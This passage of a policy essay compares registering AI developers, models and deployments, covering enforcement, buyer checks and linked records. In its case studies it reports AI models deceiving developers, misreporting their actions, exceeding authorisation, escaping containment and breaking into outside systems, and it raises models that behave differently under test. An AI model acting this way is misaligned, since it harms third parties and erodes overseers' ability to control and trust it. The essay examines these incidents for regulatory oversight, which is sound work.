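Little is known about compliance. New York's duty doesn't start until January 2027. California's has applied since January 2026. When Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* appeared that February, the state had no official reporting system, and companies had to use the contact details on the Office of Emergency Services' website. The office now has a secure portal for the summaries, but its page about the portal doesn't give the number received or name the companies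 that sent them, so outsiders can't tell which companies file thorough summaries and which file nothing.

Just before the law took effect, an expert told CalMatters (2025) that its practical impact would depend heavily on how officials enforced it. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed, among other things, to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. A week later, the state recommended further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

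### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. OpenAI's tests had found that Astra behaved more deceptively than the previous model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

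If a register like New York's had been in force, it would have listed OpenAI throughout. Officials would have known whom to call, but nothing in the entry would have given them a reason to call before the news broke.

Unless OpenAI had filed early for the October launch, a model register based on release would have had no entry for Astra, because the product was cancelled. Officials would have missed the finding that led to the cancellation. With that warning, they could have asked other developers about the same tendency, as Hadfield suggests.

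If OpenAI had been required to register Astra at the start of internal use, officials could have had an entry before September, assuming staff were using the model by then. They would have received the deception results when OpenAI next updated the entry. Registration at the start of training would have given them an entry even earlier, but without those results.

The EU may have had some notice of Astra, because the deadline for notifying the Commission can fall before release and OpenAI meant to put Astra into ChatGPT, which Europeans use. But a basic notification would have included Astra's training compute, not its test results.

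A deployment register would have had no entry for Astra, because the model had no customers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The cancellation left open whether OpenAI's own staff went on using Astra after it failed to meet that bar. A register that covered internal use could have shown whether they did.

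### Stronger models behind the public ones

Two months later, on 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

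If the companies did that, a release-based model register would hold complete entries for the weaker models and none for the strongest. An official who used it to follow the frontier, as its supporters intend, would underestimate how far the technology had advanced, and the error would grow with each model the companies held back. McKernon and colleagues assumed that danger rose most at release. That may still be true of any one model, but it is a poor reason to leave out the models that developers withhold because they are too dangerous.

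Developer registration does better here if the entry includes more than an address. New York's disclosure statement would have revealed nothing about these models. Under the regular company reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, officials would have learned of them by the next report, whatever the companies called them and whether or not they planned to release them.

Entries for internal deployments would also record how companies use their models. A model that answers staff questions in a chat window has fewer ways to cause trouble than one that can change the company's code or train its successors, but the model's entry might look the same in both cases. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is a good argument for recording internal uses.

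California may already have known about the models. Both companies are large enough that they should have sent the state summaries of their internal-use assessments in 2026, if the models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Those summaries are confidential, so the public learned about the models from employees who talked to a journalist.

### Break-ins during security tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence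 that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

OpenAI had similar trouble that summer. According to the Free Press Journal, two of its models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and a third got into Australia's health system database. Rai describes the third model as experimental, so a release-based register would probably not have listed it.

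No kind of registry entry would have revealed the configuration mistake beforehand. If Anthropic had registered the test as a deployment, it would presumably have written that the system had no internet access, because that is what it believed. A register records what the registrant believes, so an inspector or a network monitor would have had a better chance of finding the error.

If models had to be registered before testing, officials could still have learned in advance from entries with cybersecurity scores which models were capable of such a break-in. If a developer entry had described how Anthropic isolated its tests, officials could have questioned those methods, and after the first incident they could have asked every other registered developer about the same weakness. Of the three cases, this one best supports registering developers, because the fault lay in how a company ran its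 tests and not in any one model.

A deployment entry would have helped the victims most. When an unknown program enters a computer, the owner wants to know who was running it. Finding out requires an identifier on the running agent, like those Chan and colleagues proposed, and a law that covers tests as well as products. Under New York's act, giving a model to another company mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release, so an outside tester could have a model for weeks before the developer had to publish a report on it.

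California's incident-reporting rules would probably not have covered Anthropic's four cases either. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what must be reported: a loss of control or a theft of weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt at concealment. Officials and the public learned of the break-ins when Anthropic chose to disclose them.

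### The case against registering early

Early entries would often be wrong. A developer that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations may stop at half that if the results are disappointing, or double it if they are promising. The proposed federal rule addressed this with quarterly reports. Those can correct figures such as compute, but an early entry can't include test results for a model that doesn't exist yet, which are what officials need most. A register of plans is therefore more useful for forecasting how much training is coming than for judging any particular model.

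Many entries would also describe models that developers later abandoned. Developers test new designs all the time, and registering every experiment would waste their time and make the important entries hard to find. A compute threshold removes most of this problem, since few companies readily abandon training runs of 10^26 operations. It helps less with variants of a large model. A developer may make dozens of these in a month by further training, test them and discard all but one, and each could count as a model above the threshold.

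Requiring registration only when internal use begins would keep many discarded variants out of the registry. But the law would need to define internal use, because developers run a model constantly during training to check its progress. The law could say that internal use begins when people outside the training and testing teams start using the model, or when the model gets tools that can change the company's own systems. Alder would file in July under either rule. But the second rule would not cover a model that escaped during a test, and neither would the first if only testers had used the model.

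The most serious objection concerns secrecy. A thief who obtained a register of unreleased models would learn which company was ahead, what it planned to build and which models were worth stealing. If the entries included red-teaming results, the thief would also learn about dangerous abilities before anyone had built safeguards against them. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the information it wanted was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Early entries would also add to McKernon and colleagues' worry about racing, because rivals would have more time to react to a leak about a model a year from release than to a leak about one due next week.

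A government can reduce this danger by asking for less at first. An early entry could list only the developer, a code for the model, a rough compute range and a contact. The company would keep the test results until officials asked for them. But officials would have to know when to ask, and a shorter entry would have made them less likely to notice anything unusual about Astra.

Developers may fear misuse of a registry by officials as much as theft. The Center for American Progress warns that the current administration could secretly hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's for political reasons. A registry of unreleased models would give the administration advance notice of every model it could hold back. The think tank wants Congress to pair any power to restrict a model with mandatory disclosure and court review, and a law on early registration could include the same protections.

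## How the unit of record affects enforcement

When an AI system harms someone, officials have to identify the system, find the person or company responsible for it, give that party formal notice, and then fine it or make it stop. A victim who sues takes much the same steps but asks a court for the remedy.

How much a register can shorten an investigation depends on whether its entries cover developers, models or deployments. A developer's entry gives officials an address but doesn't identify the system that caused the harm. A model's entry describes the technology, and a deployment's entry records who was using it and for what purpose.

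### Where the trail ends

Three cases involve Alder, the invented developer. In the first, a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a model it pays Alder to access, and the chatbot recommends a dose that puts a customer in hospital. In the second, a stranger downloads a small model whose weights Alder has published, trains away the safeguards and uses it to break into a bank's network. In the third, an AI agent running on an Alder model rents a warehouse for a year and stops paying after two months.

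| Case | Developer register | Model register | Deployment register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chatbot | Alder's address | The version's test results, once someone has named the version | The pharmacy chain and, if the entry includes it, the version |
| Altered open-weight model | Alder, which doesn't know who took the weights | The original model, because the altered copy has no entry | Nothing, because the intruder never filed |
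| Agent that defaults | Alder, which didn't sign the lease | A version that thousands of customers may use | The operator's address, if the agent carried a valid identifier |

The chatbot is the easiest case under any register. The pharmacy's name is on its website, and Alder has billing records and probably logs, so officials who have only Alder's address can get the rest by asking. A model or deployment register would mainly save time. Officials could check the model's entry to see whether Alder's tests had found bad medical advice, and the deployment register to find other pharmacies to warn. They would still have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in the pharmacy's instructions to it.

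In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), which cites public accounts, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A model register could have given investigators more information about that model, but no register of developers, models or deployments would have identified the attacker. For that, they would need ordinary police evidence, such as network logs and records of who rented the computers.

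If the police recovered a copy of the altered weights, its hash would not match any on file. Engineers might still recognise the parent model, since light retraining leaves most weights close to their old values. Officials could then ask Alder how easy the model's safeguards were to remove, and perhaps fine it, if the law held developers responsible for what they publish.

For the unpaid rent, only the deployment register names the right defendant. But the operator may be a company with no money, in which case the landlord would win a judgment and collect nothing. The state could also revoke the agent's registration, as Hadfield suggests, so that other businesses refuse to deal with it. An operator can start another agent in minutes, though, so revoking the operator's own registration would probably be more effective.

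### Making buyers check

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on the businesses that buy models, rather than on the government, to find unregistered ones. A company that used a model without confirming its registration would face a fine that rose with the scale of use and, for large organisations, with turnover. Fines on developers would be secondary. Members of the public would not be prosecuted, because that would waste officials' time.

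Governments already require some organizations to check the people they deal with. Banks must confirm who their customers are and where their money comes from. American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before they dispense controlled drugs. Some American employers must check new staff in E-Verify, a federal online system that compares a worker's documents with government records.

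For AI, the registry would give every model a unique identifier that buyers could look up on a public page, and issue the developer a digital certificate like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. McKernon and colleagues also expect large customers to demand a guarantee of registration in their contracts. They suggest the duty on buyers could start six to twelve months after the registry opens, so businesses have time to learn about it.

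Relying on buyers to check the register works best when it lists models. If it lists developers, a buyer can confirm that the seller has registered, but all of the seller's models would pass the check, including any that officials don't know about. If it lists deployments, the buyer is often the one that has to register, so its customers would have to do the checking, and a loan applicant cannot realistically refuse a bank's use of unregistered software.

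Buyers would need to check only models that meet the threshold for registration. But a business usually won't know a model's training compute, so if it finds no entry, it can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. The registry could solve this by also listing exempt models and the exemption each developer claims, much as the EU does for systems whose providers consider them not to be high-risk.

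### A check at every call

Checking a model's status only when a contract begins would miss a later suspension. Hadfield therefore raises the possibility of checking it each time a customer's software calls the model through an API. Honest customers' systems would then stop using a suspended model almost at once.

A rule that businesses check the registry before using a model would, taken literally, require a check on every call, so every AI product in the country would depend on the registry. An outage could halt them all, and the registry could record how often each business used each model. Businesses could instead save the result of each check for an hour. A business that calls a model a million times a day would then check the registry 24 times a day, and a suspension would take effect within an hour.

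The check also depends on the seller's honesty. A business that uses a model through an API sees the answers but not the weights. In discussing audits, Hadfield points out that an outsider testing a proprietary model through an API may not know whether the developer has changed it since the test or which model received a given request. The registry could confirm that the identifier was valid, but not that the model behind the API was the registered one.

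Buyers can verify open-weight models more reliably than paid services, because they can compute the hash of the file they download and compare it with the registered one. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash, the American food delivery company, already checks the hashes of its model files. Unfortunately, developers of open-weight models also have the least reason to register them.

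### Do buyer checks raise compliance?

Germany's packaging register offers the most encouraging evidence. Companies that sell packaged goods in Germany must register and, for many kinds of packaging, pay towards its recycling. Since 1 July 2022, online marketplaces and the firms that store and ship goods for sellers have had to refuse sellers that haven't complied. The Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, counted about 230,000 registrations in autumn 2021 and 706,588 in March 2023.

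Registrations also rose because the duty to register was extended to all kinds of packaging on the day the new checks began, but the pattern of new registrations suggests that the checks mattered a good deal. *From 55,000 to 1,000,000*, a press release from ZSVR, the body that runs the register, says that nearly 750,000 companies had registered for the first time since January 2022, more than 400,000 of them from China. Foreign online sellers depend on marketplaces, whereas extending the duty to pizza boxes and takeaway cups would mostly have added local shops.

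Getting companies to register was easier than getting them to pay. Umweltbundesamt estimated free-riding at 33 to 40 per cent before the register began in 2019 and still at about 25 per cent in 2023, although it was processing many new registrants and expected a further fall. An AI registry could have the same problem if buyers checked only that an entry existed.

The evidence from E-Verify is less encouraging. *Who Signs up for E-Verify?* (Orrenius, Zavodny and Greer, 2020) uses confidential government records of the employers that signed up between 2004 and 2015. Employers were much more likely to enrol if their state required it, but even then fewer than half did. Large employers enrolled far more often than small ones. Enrolment was lower in industries that employed many unauthorised workers, the people the system is meant to detect.

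Counting workers instead of employers gives a similar result. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated that in four states with mandates, only about 56 per cent of new hires went through the system in the second quarter of 2017.

The German check probably worked better because marketplaces had to make it. A marketplace deals with thousands of sellers, has a legal department and can query the register automatically. An employer with six staff has to learn a new system for one hire a year, and may prefer not to know the answer. A government that wanted buyers to check AI models might therefore start with cloud companies, app stores and services that pass requests on to many different models. Chinese app stores already do something similar.

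### Chinese models in American companies

Hadfield argues that a duty on buyers would cover foreign developers too, because they would have to register to reach the market. This is plausible for a foreign company that sells access to its model, but less so for one that gives the weights away.

The House committees spent seven months investigating how American firms use Chinese open-weight models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them.

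Without a sale, the usual pressure on the developer largely disappears. Alibaba would lose no fees if Airbnb had to stop using Qwen, and there is no contract in which Alibaba could guarantee registration. (This may change, since the committees report that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.) A buyer rule would still bind Airbnb, which is easy to find and has a lot to lose. But Airbnb couldn't complete Qwen's registry entry itself, because it presumably doesn't know everything about how Alibaba trained the model.

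A compromise could follow EU chemicals law, which requires companies that import more than a tonne of a substance a year to register it, just as manufacturers must. A legislature could require the first American company that hosts a foreign model to register what it can find out about the model, including its source, its hash and the results of the company's own tests. The entry would lack most of the training details, but officials would at least know that the model was in use, which they often don't at present. Uren notes that spending data from services that route requests to models exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

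Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it downloads and uses only internally, partly because open-weight models were then well below the frontier. That reason no longer holds. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Exempting internal use would now leave out some very capable models.

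Renaming is another difficulty. The committees warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing its origin. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding platform Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A business that looked up Composer 2 in a registry would learn about Kimi only if the entry named the parent model.

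The committees propose several rules for buyers, though none involves a register of the kind McKernon and colleagues want. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill of materials" among the recommendations, along with a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A bill of materials lists a product's components, so it would show a buyer which model the product uses, as a deployment register does when its entries name the underlying model.

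The existing federal ban targets a developer. An order made public in October 2026 keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems, and the committees want to extend the restrictions to other Chinese developers. A ban on a named company is easy to understand, but an official can't apply it to a renamed copy of the company's model without knowing where the copy came from. The China FIREWALL Act, a pending bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would raise the same problem by stopping agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models. An agency can comply with such a law only if the seller knows what its product contains and discloses it.

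### What a suspension stops

Suppose buyers do check the registry, so that suspending an entry stops the developer, model or deployment it covers. The pharmacy's chatbot runs on the new version of Alder's large model, which 249 other customers and Alder's own chatbot also use.

| Suspended entry | What has to stop | Systems affected, out of 403 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | All the company's models and products, and perhaps its training and research | 403 |
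| The new version | Every product built on it | 251 |
| The pharmacy's chatbot | One use | 1 |

If the pharmacy wrote bad instructions for its chatbot, suspending the chatbot solves the problem without affecting anyone else. If the model recommends dangerous doses wherever people use it, officials working from a deployment register would have to send orders to many businesses, and would miss any that hadn't registered. Suspending the model version stops all of those deployments at once, but it also cuts off Alder's coding customers, who never ask about medicines. Officials could limit the disruption by suspending the version for medical uses only, but then they would need to know who was using it for medicine.

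Suspending Alder would be appropriate if the company had lied repeatedly or lost control of its security. It would be a drastic response to one bad model, because it would also shut down the transcription service and everything else Alder runs. A badly drafted order might even stop engineers from fixing the fault.

Businesses also need time to replace a model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. If officials suspended only Alder's new version and Alder restored the previous one, some of its customers could switch back within hours. If officials suspended the whole family, those customers would have to rebuild their products on another model. For a fault that isn't urgent, officials could set a deadline, or bar new customers and let existing ones continue for a while.

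A suspension also depends on the technical means to carry it out. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but California chose not to require this ability. According to a mid-2025 California State Assembly analysis, the bill that became SB 53 addressed shutdown only through disclosure. SB 1047, the state's unsuccessful 2024 bill, would have required developers to keep the means to shut a model down.

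Suspending a registration cannot disable published weights. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that studies China, notes that the United States has no legal tools to regulate them and that anyone who holds them can run them offline. Suspension could still affect companies that obey the law. If officials suspended the developer Moonshot, other companies could keep hosting its Kimi K3 model, a possibility Scientific American mentions. Suspending Kimi K3 would require those hosts to stop too. For open-weight models, registering the model therefore gives the state more power than registering the developer.

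### Threats that people believe

A severe penalty deters companies only if they believe officials will use it. A government is unlikely to close a company for filing a form late if hospitals and banks rely on its models, and the company's lawyers will know this. Suspending one model is a more believable threat, and the US government did something close to it in June 2026, when its export controls took Fable and Mythos out of public access. Stopping a single deployment is more believable still, and Chinese regulators do it routinely.

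The chance of getting caught also matters. Most states with E-Verify mandates can revoke an offender's business licence, which is about as harsh as suspending a developer. Orrenius and colleagues think many employers ignore the mandate anyway because they are unlikely to be caught. But *Early Evidence Suggests E-Verify Laws Deter Hiring Of Unauthorized Workers* (Arvelo and Litan, 2013) compared industries in six states and concluded that strict penalties probably do raise compliance.

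If registering costs a business $2,000 and inspectors catch one offender in 50, the fine has to exceed $100,000 before registering is cheaper, on average, than ignoring the law. That would be a harsh penalty for a small firm that forgot to register a hiring tool. If a register covers only five to ten famous developers, a missing one is obvious, so a fine somewhat larger than the cost of compliance should be enough. New York's small daily penalty, together with the unpaid fee, may therefore be adequate.

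Fines for more serious breaches need to suit companies of very different sizes. California cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to the California State Assembly. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion.

McKernon and colleagues prefer a percentage of annual turnover, and cite the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global turnover. In 2023 Meta's Irish company received a fine of €1.2 billion under that law, about 2 per cent of turnover. A 4 per cent maximum would expose the smaller developer to a fine of up to $20 million and the larger one to up to $800 million. But a percentage fine would be very small for a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales, so a law should probably set a fixed minimum too.

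A fine set as a percentage of turnover can be disproportionate when the registry records deployments. If a supermarket group with $50 billion in sales forgets to register one scheduling tool, a 4 per cent fine would be $2 billion. The law would have to base the percentage on something smaller, such as the revenue of the business unit that used the tool. Registering models raises a similar question, because a developer may earn very little from the model it failed to register.

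Daily fines have less evidence behind them than buyer checks do. McKernon and colleagues cite Britain's register of overseas entities, whose rules allow a fine for each day until an offender complies, as a precedent for daily fines but not as proof that they work. Daily fines suit missing entries, because the offender can end the fine by filing. They suit false entries less well, because nobody knows that a fine should be accruing until someone discovers the falsehood.

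### Finding false entries

California has tried to combine trust in developers with official checks, an approach that Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify". So far, the checks are the weaker part. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stricter AI rules, but its criticism is fair on this point because an earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, which amendments removed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Ziosi and colleagues also think the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

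Whistleblowers can reveal things that don't appear on any form. SB 53 protects employees who report that a large developer has made materially false or misleading statements about its safety framework, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. But employees can report only what someone at the company has noticed. Anthropic believed that its cybersecurity tests were isolated from the internet, so nobody there could have reported the error. California also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which is fair to developers, but officials still need a way to discover honest mistakes.

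Sufficiently independent auditors might discover them. McKernon and colleagues describe what can go wrong when governments leave checking to private parties. Reliance on credit ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and investigators criticized how Boeing had certified its own aircraft for the US aviation authority. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A government could assign the auditors itself or repeat a sample of their work.

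Inspection is the most direct method of enforcement. The US Federal Select Agent Program keeps a register of organisations that handle dangerous germs and toxins. It sends inspectors to confirm what these organisations have reported about security and runs background checks on key staff. Officials could do the same for developers. If the register listed ten companies, an inspector could visit each one every year.

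The basic facts about a developer are the easiest to verify. Officials can check its name, address and owners against company registers, tax records and published accounts without knowing anything about AI. Its security measures take more effort to verify, but an inspector can enter the buildings where they are used.

Model entries are the hardest to verify. To confirm a figure for training compute, an inspector needs the developer's records of chip use and enough expertise to notice what is missing from them. To confirm test results, the inspector has to rerun the tests on the same weights, which requires access inside the company and a comparison of hashes to check that the weights match. Even then, the model might behave differently because it detects the test. Volkswagen installed software to make its cars do something similar in emissions tests, and the resulting $4.3 billion penalty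 shows that false figures can be very expensive once discovered. For an open-weight model, outside researchers can do much of this checking, apart from the compute and the training data.

A single deployment entry is fairly easy to check. An inspector can visit a bank, ask to see the software that ranks loan applications and read the supplier's invoice. Inspectors can't visit every bank, shop and clinic, so most entries would go unchecked. They could estimate how many entries were wrong by visiting 200 registered businesses, picked at random, each year. They would have to visit unregistered businesses to estimate how many entries were missing.

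## Registries that link developers, models and deployments

A government can register developers, models and deployments, and include in each entry the identifiers of the others it depends on. The entry for a bank's loan software, for example, could show which company's model the software runs on, so an inspector wouldn't have to learn this from a supplier's invoice. US regulators have linked their records of medical devices, pesticides and aircraft in this way for years, but auditors have found gaps in all three sets of records.

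### Medical devices

A company that makes medical devices for the American market registers each of its establishments with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) so that the agency knows where they are, according to Mallis's *Device Registration and Listing*. The company then lists the devices it handles at each establishment. One device can involve several companies. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about New Device Registration and Listing Requirements*, a contract manufacturer must register and list even if it sends the finished device back to the company that designed it, and an importer must identify the manufacturers.

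The device also carries a unique identifier on its label. The FDA's *UDI Basics* describes a fixed part, which identifies the company and the version or model, and a variable part, which can include a batch number, serial number or expiry date. The fixed part is like a number for a version of an AI model, while a serial number is closer to one for a single deployment. The FDA's public database contains only the fixed part, and it doesn't show who uses a device. If a pacemaker is faulty, officials can find its maker, but they can find the patients only if somebody recorded the identifier during surgery.

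Claim forms for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, named the operation but had no field to identify the device. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) studied seven heart devices that manufacturers had recalled or that had failed early. Its report, *Shortcomings of Device Claims Data Complicate and Potentially Increase Medicare Costs*, estimated that replacing them had cost Medicare $1.5 billion and patients another $140 million in the ten years to the end of 2014. The missing field prevented officials from working out the total cost for all faulty devices and made it harder to spot bad devices early.

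Efforts to add the field have gone on for more than a decade. X12, which writes the electronic format for claims, has included a place for the fixed part since autumn 2020, but in 2023 a federal advisory committee recommended against adopting the new format. The FDA (2023) replied that the parties had been discussing the idea since 2013 and, to meet objections about cost, had already limited it to high-risk implants and to cases where the hospital and the insurer both agreed. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the programme was still processing claims in an older version of the format in April 2026.

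From 2027, under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), Medicare will instead ask hospitals about implants through a different programme. According to WEDI (2026), a health data group, hospitals must attest that they store each implant's complete identifier in their electronic records. This is useful, but the FDA's letter had pointed out that patients often go elsewhere for later care, where staff may not be able to see those records.

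The FDA had numbered the products well, but the records of their use, which other organisations keep, were weaker. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems has a similar gap, because providers don't have to record which general-purpose model a system contains.

### Pesticides

A pesticide label shows a registration number, which identifies the product and the company that holds its registration, and an establishment number, which identifies the place where the product was last produced or labelled, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Label Review Training*. If another company sells the product under its own brand, it adds its company number to the end of the registration number, so the renamed product can still be traced to the original. A similar number on Cursor's Composer 2 would have let buyers trace it to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

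An annual report links each pesticide to the factories that make it. Each establishment must list the registration number of every pesticide it makes and the amounts it produced and distributed, and must file even if it made nothing. The EPA's *Pesticide Establishment Registration and Reporting* warns that a missing report can bring a penalty of up to $7,500 or the loss of the establishment's registration. Officials who discover contamination at one factory can use these reports to find out which products it made that year.

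The EPA has had more trouble linking products to harm. In February 2024 its inspector general reported on complaints that Seresto flea collars had injured pets. Officials knew which product was involved and which companies had registered it. But the inspector general found that critical details were missing for many reported deaths, and that the agency's incident system didn't collect enough data to judge whether the collars posed an unreasonable risk. The companies had to send only aggregate figures, so the EPA had asked the current and former registrants for more data.

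An AI register could fail in the same way if developers reported only the number of incidents each quarter. To look for a cause, officials would need at least the model version, system and date for each incident.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, and the approval covers every aircraft of that type. Each aircraft has its own registration, and an airline also needs a certificate to operate. If engineers find a fault in a type, the FAA can use the register to find the owners of the affected aircraft and send them safety notices. For AI, a model version corresponds to the aircraft type, and a deployment corresponds to an individual aircraft.

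The American register has about 300,000 aircraft. Unlike most countries' registers, it records owners but not operators, as the law firm Vedder Price (2020) points out. An aircraft's operator can be very different from its owner. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) described a case in which a foreign government operated an American-registered aircraft for nearly a year, until it crashed.

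An aircraft's owner can also be hard to identify. GAO's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud* (2020) found that the FAA generally relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility and did not verify key information. People could hide behind shell companies and trusts, and most of the FAA's data on those arrangements was in files that computers couldn't easily analyse. GAO recommended a common identifier for owners and the people connected with them, so that an investigator could find every aircraft linked to one person. The FAA agreed and, as of March 2023, planned to introduce the identifier by June 2024. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April 2024.

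### Alder's linked record

Alder, the invented developer, has two model families and, since its update, six versions, one of which it has withdrawn. Its models and products account for 403 deployments, but only 40 are sensitive uses such as credit and hiring. If the law required deployment entries only for sensitive uses, the linked record would have 49 entries, counting the developer, both families and all six versions.

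| Entry | Number | Example of an identifier | Main fields | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | C-2915 | Legal name, owners, contacts, address for legal papers, security measures | None needed |
| Model family | 2 | F-1184 | Size, training compute, data and test results of the most capable version | The company responsible |
| Model version | 6 | V-5041, plus the hash of the weights | Release date; on the market or withdrawn | Its family and any parent models |
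| Use above the risk line | 40 | U-8820 | Operator, purpose, and a contact who can stop it | Every model version it calls |

Alder would file nine of these entries, and its customers would file one each. The customers wouldn't need company entries because they could give their existing business registration numbers.

The identifiers in the table are deliberately arbitrary. The EPA includes the company's number in the product's number, which makes a label easy to read. But when a company transfers a product to another company, the number has to change or it identifies the wrong company.

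Each link should have start and end dates. Otherwise, officials investigating a decision made in March might find only the model version that the operator switched to in June.

### Systems with several models

Suppose one of the 40 uses is a bank's loan system. The bank reads scanned payslips with a small model from another firm, Birch, and ranks the applicants with Alder's new version. The system's entry therefore needs links to both models. Other banks may use Birch's reader with a different developer's model, in which case the reader's number would appear in their entries too.

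A form with a single box for "model" could record only one of the bank's two models. The American claims format avoids this problem by allowing a hospital to enter up to nine device identifiers on one claim. If 10 of the 40 uses call two model versions each and the other 30 call one, the register needs 50 links between uses and versions.

A model may also be built from another company's model. If Birch made its reader by retraining an open-weight model, the reader's entry should name that model as its parent. Officials who found a fault in the parent could then search for models built from it. A developer that combined two models, or trained one on the outputs of another, would have to name more than one earlier model.

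Birch's reader may be far too small to need registration by itself. A linked register could require a short entry for any model, however small, once a registered use depends on it. Officials would then have a record of the small models that registered uses depend on, without registering thousands of harmless ones.

### Following a fault

In this imaginary case, several people complain that the bank has refused them loans they could easily afford. A regulator opens entry U-8820 and sees that the system was calling two models on the dates of the refusals. Alder's new version is the obvious one to suspect because it ranks the applicants.

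The regulator finds that 25 of the 40 registered deployments call Alder's new version, and that six of the 25 also use Birch's reader. It asks all 25 operators to recheck a sample of decisions. Only the six that use the reader find mistakes. Three more systems, which use the reader with another developer's model, have the same problem. Birch's engineers then discover that the reader has been treating weekly wages as monthly ones.

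The regulator can warn all nine operators the same day. If the bank's entry had named only Alder, officials might have suspended Alder's new version, which 251 systems depend on, and the mistakes would have continued in the other three.

The links narrowed the search, but the operators still had to check their decisions, and Birch had to find the fault. A shop that uses the same reader to file receipts would not be in the registry, because its use falls below the risk threshold. Birch would have to use its own customer list to warn the shop.

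### Following a sale

Next, Alder sells its small model family to a company called Cedar. On the day of the sale, Alder's link to family F-1184 ends and Cedar's begins. Cedar needs a company entry if it doesn't have one. The versions stay in the same family and keep their numbers, so the businesses that use them don't have to change anything.

If the family and version numbers had included Alder's company number, as a pesticide's registration number does, the sale would have caused much more work. If eight registered uses called the small models, for example, someone would have had to correct those eight entries as well as the entries for the family and its two versions.

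The old link should stay in the record with its end date. Someone harmed a month before the sale could then find both companies, although the law or the contract of sale would have to settle which one was liable. Cedar would also need Alder's test results and incident reports. The Seresto case shows why, because the EPA had to get its data from former as well as current registrants.

To avoid losing track of the models, the law could keep Alder responsible for the entry until Cedar accepted it.

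### Support for combining records

Hadfield wants a register of models, mainly for regulators, and another of AI agents, mainly for courts. Hadfield also expects legislatures to make rules about how developers must train agents before the agents may do business. Officials could enforce these rules through the agent register only if each agent's entry linked to the entry for the model it runs on.

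Such a link would connect a public register to a confidential one. A supplier dealing with an agent might see the model's number and whether its registration was valid, while only officials could open the model's entry.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid law that would regulate all of a company's risky activities if it develops even one large model. The threshold for a large model could be $100 million spent on training compute instead of a number of operations. They leave open which mix of company, model and use rules is best.

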